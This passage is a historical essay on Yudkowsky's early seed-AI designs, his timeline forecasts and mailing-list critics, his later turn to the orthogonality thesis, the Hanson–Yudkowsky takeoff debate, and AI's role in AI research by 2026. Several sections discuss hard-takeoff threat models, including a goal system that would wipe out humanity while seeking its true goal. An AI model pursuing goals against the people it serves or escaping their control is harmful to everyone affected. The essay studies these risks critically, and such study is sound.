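Flare survived as an open-source project. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported that the Institute started it that July under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. In the foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), the developers expected to solve problems with it that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. Yudkowsky was more restrained on SL4 a few weeks later, calling Flare necessary but saying it would not determine the shape of the AI.

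The change of strategy also removed the products that were supposed to pay for the research. In January 2002 Yudkowsky presented this as an advantage of being a nonprofit. He argued that the Institute could aim directly for seed AI and accept useful applications whenever they turned up, while a company would have to convince its investors that shortcuts were a mistake.

### The second design

The better theory was "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", a 180K document that Yudkowsky announced on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described it as a guide to building a general intelligence that also dealt with the special problems of one that rewrites itself. It had reached version 2.2 by October. Its successor in 2001 was "General Intelligence and Seed AI", or GISAI, and the new title emphasised general intelligence,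 which Yudkowsky now saw as most of the work. In February 2002 he guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10 per cent and Friendliness, meaning deliberately designed benevolence, the other 10.

He now described a mind as four layers on top of code. The lowest layer is the sensory modalities, which a mind uses to perceive things and form mental images of them. Concepts are built from modalities. A mind that has the concepts "triangular" and "lightbulb" can combine them to picture a triangular lightbulb, even if it has never seen one. Thoughts are structures of concepts, and problem-solving is built from thoughts. Yudkowsky (2002) kept this scheme in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written for a book Ben Goertzel was co-editing, and called the top layer "deliberation".

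In that paper Yudkowsky renewed his complaint about simple theories of mind, which he now called "physics envy". He compared the parts of a mind to the organs of a body. A body stops working without a heart, and he argued that an AI likewise needs all its essential parts from the start, even if each is crude. The first working AI might therefore be a complete but "imbecilic" mind that would help to build the rest of itself. He was also more cautious than before about EURISKO, calling its results controversial and possibly exaggerated a little. He advised AI researchers to assume that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after they have allowed for this.

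### From billiard balls to machine code

In August, Yudkowsky (2001) told SL4 how the work would proceed in *Milestones for GISAI*. First, each part of the AI would work in isolation. Then all the parts would work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and debug the system until it could complete it, using only general machinery and no code written specially for that thought. After that, they would work on three abilities in parallel: forming symbols, combining symbols into thoughts, and letting one thought set off another.

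The planned steps were small. The programmers would first write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then go on to "three sets of four billiard balls" and a general symbol for "number". Next they would delete the symbol for three balls and put the AI in a simulated world where the idea was obvious and useful, to see whether it formed the symbol itself. Yudkowsky expected forming "number" unaided to be extremely difficult. He guessed that the AI could learn noughts and crosses once it could produce real sequences of thoughts.

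Yudkowsky divided the project into three stages. In the first, the AI reaches general intelligence while EURISKO-like heuristics improve one another in the background. In the second, it understands its own design well enough to rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, people teach it or give it more hardware until its skills reach human levels and the Singularity follows. He thought the third stage would probably be the quickest.

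Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would most likely happen some time before the AI was fully equal to a person, but he would not rule out an earlier one. He believed he knew how to build many things that together should be enough for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he wanted the structure of Friendliness complete before the AI began to rewrite itself in machine code.

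### Objections to the design

Eugene Leitl, a regular on Extropians, had rejected the whole approach in September 1999, writing that human-coded AI would "never become relevant". He preferred artificial life, in which people write a program that can evolve and let its descendants adapt to one another rapidly on massively parallel hardware. Evolution had produced minds without any understanding of how they work, so he thought the builders of an AI did not need that understanding either. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open how much computing such a search would take, and natural evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years.

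Brian Atkins, speaking for the Institute on the list in October 2000, said it had no plans to use evolutionary programming. Yudkowsky gave one reason in his 2002 paper, which was that evolution cannot plan ahead, so a complicated organ evolves only if each step is immediately useful. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes and each is present in a fifth of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 then has a complete eye, so selection has little chance to favor the combination. A human designer can add all five parts in one upgrade. But the designer has to know which parts to add, and Leitl's method was attractive because it did not require that knowledge.

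Jim Fehlinger (April 2001), who called himself an amateur in the field, found Yudkowsky's summary of the layers "too static" in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*. He quoted at length from *Going Inside*, John McCrone's book about the brain. McCrone writes that brain activity has to develop, and that no neuron or region reaches a meaningful output until the whole brain has had time to settle. Each part's response therefore comes to reflect what the rest of the brain is doing. Fehlinger argued that the brain is the only known example of what AI researchers want to build, and that they tend to give symbols too large a role because language impresses them.

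"Static?!" replied Yudkowsky. "There are four layers of behavior here!" He expected some of that behaviour to emerge without anyone designing it, and said he would simply add another layer if a mind turned out to need one. This does not fully answer the criticism, because McCrone argues that influence runs up and down between the levels all the time, while Yudkowsky's summary only describes how each level is built from the one below. But Fehlinger gave no reason why a mind that isn't a brain would have to work the way McCrone describes.

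Fehlinger also thought that Yudkowsky's "burning desire" for a runaway Singularity was a weakness to guard against, and that the truth had to come first. Yudkowsky answered that the desire could help as well as hurt. Because he got his satisfaction from imagining the outcome, he didn't need to be attached to any particular theory of how to reach it, and he tried not to be attached even to the belief that it was possible. This may have kept him from clinging to a failed design, but it did less to keep him from thinking, each time, that the new design was nearly good enough.

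The Australian writer Damien Broderick said Fehlinger had helped him identify a central problem with Yudkowsky's outlines. Broderick had long favoured models of the mind based on Hopfield networks, in which artificial neurons settle from a partial or noisy pattern into a stored one, and he wondered how anyone would imitate this with off-the-shelf components. Yudkowsky thought these networks were fine for problems with a single layer but could not imagine a triangular lightbulb. Anders Sandberg, who worked on neural models of memory, agreed that a single Hopfield network was "rather boring", but said the interesting things happened when researchers connected several. A network that could imagine the lightbulb did not seem impossible to him, although keeping the right features together would be complicated. He suspected that old philosophical habits were making the subject harder than necessary.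 His reply weakened Yudkowsky's case against networks but did not show that the layered design would fail.

### Goertzel on code and language

Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI, had read version 2.2 of Yudkowsky's design by October 2000. Yudkowsky reported that month that Goertzel expected an AI to grow slowly more intelligent within a human economy. In April 2001 Goertzel estimated that his Webmind engine was one to three years from being a real AI.

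Yudkowsky and Goertzel's sharpest disagreement on SL4 came in June 2002, over what an AI would learn first. Yudkowsky expected it to understand source code well before human language, because it can experiment with code quickly and because code does not refer to an outside world that the AI has never seen. Goertzel thought that changing one's own code intelligently was harder than mastering a language, and pointed out that most people can talk but most can't code. He argued that conversation needs broad knowledge but mostly simple reasoning. As an exception, he made up a sentence in which each man owns some dog and all the girls have a pet name for it. He said such nested conditions are rare in English but similar ones are common in ordinary programs.

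People evolved to speak but not to program, so the evidence from people is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky's codic cortex was meant to give an AI the missing talent for programming. Goertzel had a better argument, based on how programmers learn. They pick up methods by reading other people's code and working with experienced colleagues, much as mathematicians learn to prove theorems by reading proofs, and would learn far more slowly without those examples. An AI in the same position would need much human knowledge before it could redesign itself. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel did not know in advance how the AI would absorb such knowledge, and Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed idea. He thought it "very unlikely" that Yudkowsky's approach would lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future, but added that he would be happy to be wrong.

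Goertzel and Yudkowsky had also discussed what counts as self-modification. In February Goertzel had distinguished minds like the human brain, which learn new ways of thinking while their basic mechanisms stay fixed, from minds that could alter or replace those mechanisms. Yudkowsky called the first kind weak self-improvement and the second strong. He conceded that strong self-improvement might be slower than exponential at first, although it might be faster than exponential later.

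### The date moves to 2008

In October 2000 Andrew Lias objected to naming dates. AI researchers had embarrassed themselves with overconfident forecasts, and he feared that people who warned about the Singularity would lose their credibility like preachers who announce the day of the Rapture. He argued that nobody knew how hard the problem was, and recalled Vinge's remark that if the brain were five or six orders of magnitude more complex than people thought, copying its intelligence might be impossible in practice. Even if the extra complexity affected only the hardware needed, it would add 25 to 30 years, assuming computing power doubled every eighteen months. Leitl replied that one could still assign probabilities. His own peaked slightly after 2020, and he would be surprised if the Singularity had not come by 2050. Lias privately agreed but would not stake his reputation on it.

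In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001) quoted Yudkowsky in January as having moved the date from 2025 to 2008. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had thought he might well miss a 2010 deadline, but now he expected to beat it. He said the main reason was that he no longer imagined the seed AI as the joint work of the whole human race. He had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

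Yudkowsky had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match a person by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps in half a second. A calculation of 10,000 such steps would take it 50 seconds, so it has to use enormous numbers of neurons at once to get an answer in time. A chip that performs a billion steps a second would finish the same calculation in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain uses most of its computing power to make up for being slow. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a reduction of this size would be reached 15 to 20 years sooner. That is enough on its own to move the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010, so the new date could rest entirely on a guess about how the brain uses its computing power.

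The next day Samantha Atkins asked for evidence, peer review, a development plan and a plan for funding and staff. "Where is the beef?" she wrote. Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The Institute still needed tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to start from, the money to hire them and the engineers themselves. He said he was not making a career out of the argument about neurons, and he had to make his best guess whether or not anyone had reviewed it. Another subscriber, Hibbert, felt that Atkins was demanding too much of a personal projection, but Yudkowsky was also raising support for a project on the same schedule. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes a 2001 forecast that the team's final AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

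Another doubt concerned hardware. An earlier version of the plan would have run the AI across the internet, but Yudkowsky dropped that idea, largely because it invited regulation and protest. In May 2001 he still thought a seed AI might use the internet's computers, and James Rogers objected that slow connections ruled out essentially every plausible design for an AI. Yudkowsky answered that seeing in three dimensions would sound just as hopeless to beings who had evolved to write code. But skill at programming does not make signals cross a network faster, so the AI would need a way of thinking that tolerated the delay.

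In October 2001 Leitl joked that a forecaster who chose 2040 or 2050 could escape embarrassment by retiring to a home for the elderly or a cryonics company's storage flask. Yudkowsky took the point seriously and replied that fear of looking foolish was a poor basis for strategy. He put a 90% probability on the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" unless a nuclear war or a revolt against machines destroyed the technology. "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong," he wrote. To be that confident, he had to be nearly sure both of the trend in hardware, which anybody could extrapolate, and of a theory of mind that nobody had yet turned into a working program.

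## What Yudkowsky withdrew, what he kept, and how the claims stand in 2026

On his home page, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat "anything from 2001 or earlier" as the work of a different person who happens to have his name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." An older version of the notice described 2002 and 2003 as doubtful. Taken literally, the notice covers nearly all the seed-AI documents, yet on the same page he says that he works on AI that could rewrite itself and so become more intelligent. The documents combined a belief about morality, a policy of haste, a design for a mind and a forecast of how fast it would improve. Yudkowsky abandoned the belief and the policy in about 2002 and had moved away from the design by 2004, but he kept the forecast.

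### Whether a superintelligence would find the right goals

The 1998 design left the AI to work out what was worth doing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, doubted that this was safe. In the message that Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 6 December, Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He argued that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why that should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence.

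In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of several essays he wrote in September 2008 about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky describes how he began to change his mind. In 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, which would give them a reason to support a rival project. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret having helped. So he began to ask how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality, which he thought was a small repair to a sound theory.

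The repair grew into a long document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* described the design features that would make an AI benevolent and the ways its psychology would differ from a person's. Yudkowsky now treated benevolence as something to engineer, but he had not withdrawn the older belief. He writes in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he still regarded Friendly AI as a precaution for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". In *Singularity Fun Theory* (January 2002), an essay on whether people would run out of fun in an endless life, he still allowed that an objective morality might make the subject irrelevant.

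Yudkowsky changed his mind late in 2002, while trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes, although it neither thought nor evolved. Until then, as he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he had only contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The third example showed him that each of them "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

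This idea separates what a mind knows from what it pursues. Suppose a machine chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, *P* is the machine's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and *U* is the score it gives that outcome. Greater intelligence improves *P* and helps the machine find better actions, but it provides no reason to replace *U*. If one plan for a factory would produce vaccines and another paperclips, the machine picks whichever *U* scores higher, and better predictions make it more effective either way. Bostrom later named the general claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, the orthogonality thesis.

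Yudkowsky also found the fault in his argument that meaninglessness cancels out of the calculation. He had given every action in a meaningless world a value of zero. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he points out that 100 would have worked just as well, since any value shared by all actions drops out of the comparison. His more serious mistake was assuming that "right" means whatever argument would compel any mind at all. That left out the case in which outcomes matter greatly to people but no argument would make a machine care about them. This case does not cancel, because the machine's actions then make an enormous difference.

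Yudkowsky concluded that his early goal system would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This is the expected result if an AI gathers the means to any goal while it waits to discover the true one, and no true one exists.

Yudkowsky thought the mailing lists had done little to cause his mistake or to correct it. In an SL4 post of 29 December 2004, he asked whether he would have been so wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) if people on the Extropians list had not kept bothering him about it, and said he would have been. He blamed his parents and others who had told him, earlier in his life, that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and learning to argue against it had prepared him to be wrong about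 machines. Bostrom's objection was similar enough that Yudkowsky may have taken it for the same claim. The 2008 essays are recollections, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events or even the year, but the 2004 post shows that he had publicly admitted the error by then.

### From full speed to a halt

Yudkowsky originally wanted any superintelligence, by any method, as soon as possible. In 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts said that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, he replied that diamond walls do not stop a nuclear weapon, and he realised for the first time that humanity's survival was at stake. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that he then decided AI had to come first, and he acknowledges that this had been his plan all along. The race that set the 2010 deadline in the *Plan* therefore only gave him a new reason for the same policy, though it may still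 have been a good one. His habit of finding such reasons helps to explain why *Creating Friendly AI* did not slow him down. In 2001 he gave up the open-source project but still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money.

The insight into optimization ended this as well. "I knew I had to stop," he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had to admit that he was not ready to write code and did not yet know how to build a safe AI, an admission he thought would badly damage anyone's status in the field. He had previously argued that a project could reasonably go ahead with incomplete knowledge because delay was dangerous too. He now saw that even if such an argument was excellent, the machine could still kill everyone. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He does not mention Samantha Atkins, who had asked him for evidence and a development plan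 nearly two years earlier.

Yudkowsky kept the urgency in another form. By 2004 he wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM". FOOM was his word for a hard takeoff, and he thought the careless project was the easier of the two. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, argued that if making an AI friendly takes longer than making it powerful, a group that insists on doing both will probably not be first. Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a separate part that a builder could add or leave out: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He also thought that people who watch their rivals cannot see what the problem requires of them.

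This answers anyone who wants to win by skipping the safety work, but Legg's point about timing remains. If a careful project needs twenty years and a careless one needs ten, the careful one makes no difference unless somebody delays the careless one or persuades its builders to use the safety research. Yudkowsky still saw the work as his own side's job. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he complained that civilization was not dealing with AI friendliness on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". The Singularity Institute had by then been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

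MIRI later turned to delaying other AI developers. In January 2024, it acknowledged that it had begun by trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. By then, its main effort was informing policymakers and the public.

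### The design and its replacement

Yudkowsky dropped the architecture less formally. In the 2004 post he says he misses the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now wanted a complete theory that everything would fit into, and would use only algorithms he understood. He also ruled out probabilistic self-modification, in which an AI makes changes to itself because they will probably turn out well. An AI that rewrites itself thousands of times needs better odds, because if each change has a one in a thousand chance of damaging its goals, the chance that the goals survive a thousand changes is only about 37 per cent.

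His judgment on the 2002 paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", was harsher. By 2008 he believed that he had been writing about the evolution of human intelligence when he thought he was writing about AI. When the draft appeared online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether the proposed AI was too close to a human mind, since Yudkowsky had described levels of organisation in human thought and then given the machine the same ones. Yudkowsky answered that people could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he calls this an excuse, and compares it to believing that a flying machine needs feathers. Gilliam had seen part of the problem before Yudkowsky did, although Yudkowsky credits the story for his change of mind.

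AI researchers then succeeded with a method quite unlike either design. The programmers of a large language model write a training procedure and a fairly uniform network, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The procedure shows the network text, measures how badly the network predicted the next word or fragment, and shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can write prose and code. Further training rewards it for completing tasks. Its skill at programming comes largely from code that people wrote, and nobody builds a domdule for source code. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had rejected the hope that a few simple principles and a great deal of hardware or knowledge would produce a mind, but modern AI is much closer to that hope than to his collection of hand-built parts.

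Yudkowsky accepts this description of today's systems and regards it as bad news. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call them "grown, not crafted". A seed AI was supposed to understand its own source code. A language model can read the short program that trained it, but its abilities are in its numerical weights, which neither the model nor its makers can read like a program. It therefore can't look through its own design, see why each part is there and replace it with a better one, as the *Plan* expected Elisson to do.

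Such a model can help to build the next one by writing software for experiments, running them, interpreting the results and suggesting changes to the training. Somebody then has to find the computing power for a new training run, which may occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The cycle of improvement depends on data centres, experiments and the people who direct them, much as Max More had argued in 1998, rather than running inside one program as Yudkowsky expected.

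### The forecast he kept

Yudkowsky kept his belief in a hard takeoff after giving up the design that had first led him to it. In the 2004 post, he was replying to Justin Corwin, an AI researcher on SL4 who had tried to estimate what AI would be worth to investors. Corwin expected a series of plateaus, with years of useful products in between. Yudkowsky objected that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. He argued that a graph of an AI's ability against its hardware, efficiency or knowledge might well show plateaus, but a graph against time would look different, because the AI's ability would feed back into all three.

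Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their dispute in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky again argued that an AI, unlike people, would improve the thing doing the improving. He now said that only a finely balanced rate of diminishing returns would keep such a process from either dying out or exploding. This claim about what is likely is more defensible than the mathematical version of 1998, but it still needs evidence about how fast returns diminish. Hanson still expected many small innovations, which competing firms would copy from one another, so that no single project would leave the rest of the economy behind.

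In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky came closer to what Hanson had asked for in 1998. He framed the dispute as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself, and he called for formal models to test against history. Much of his own evidence came from human evolution. Brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, and he saw no sign that each further gain in intelligence had required far more natural selection than the last. That counts against a steep rise in difficulty over this range, but it is weaker evidence about an AI, which would start from a different place and search for designs by other means.

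By 2016 Yudkowsky was stating the premise more cautiously. In the version that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2016), very rapid gains in capability were possible, but people might avoid them by deliberate effort. Caplan disagreed even with this "at least in spirit" and thought Hanson had won the debate. The next year DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned go entirely by playing against itself, and after three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side and admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. The result shows that a machine can quickly pass the human level in one field. But AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, and its simple combination of one network with a search procedure was not based on the elaborate minds he had once planned.

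After the discussion of his 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel maintained that great confidence in a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, because the arguments had large gaps and their supporters had not yet dealt with many of the possible replies. He noted that later arguments for a slow takeoff had persuaded a number of people. One commenter answered that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's originality, but a weaker defence of the confidence Garfinkel was criticising.

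### AI improving AI in 2026

Yudkowsky told Corwin in 2004 that if AI kept pace with the computing power people produced, there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". If it reached a threshold below the human level and then took off at once, "this decade does not exist". The first scenario describes the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 well. AI became a large industry, and its models overtook most people at one task after another without any of them rewriting itself into a superintelligence in a few days. His expectation that the takeoff would start before an AI was fully equal to a person therefore now looks much weaker. A takeoff from a higher starting point remains possible, and AI's growing part in AI research is the best evidence on how likely it is.

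AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. This is recursive self-improvement only in a looser sense than Yudkowsky's, because people still direct the work and no model redesigns itself. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work is left for people. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.33 times as fast, because the other three quarters would take as long as before. If AI did nine tenths of it instantly, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the speedup would therefore come late, and the last tasks AI takes over may also be the hardest.

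AI could do much of the research without making progress faster. In Hanson's 1998 example, the AI gets faster while the next improvement gets harder, and the two effects can roughly cancel. The pace would then stay the same, but it would slow down without AI. A steady pace would also fit the simpler explanation that AI was not yet contributing much. Telling the two apart would require knowing how fast a company would have advanced without its models.
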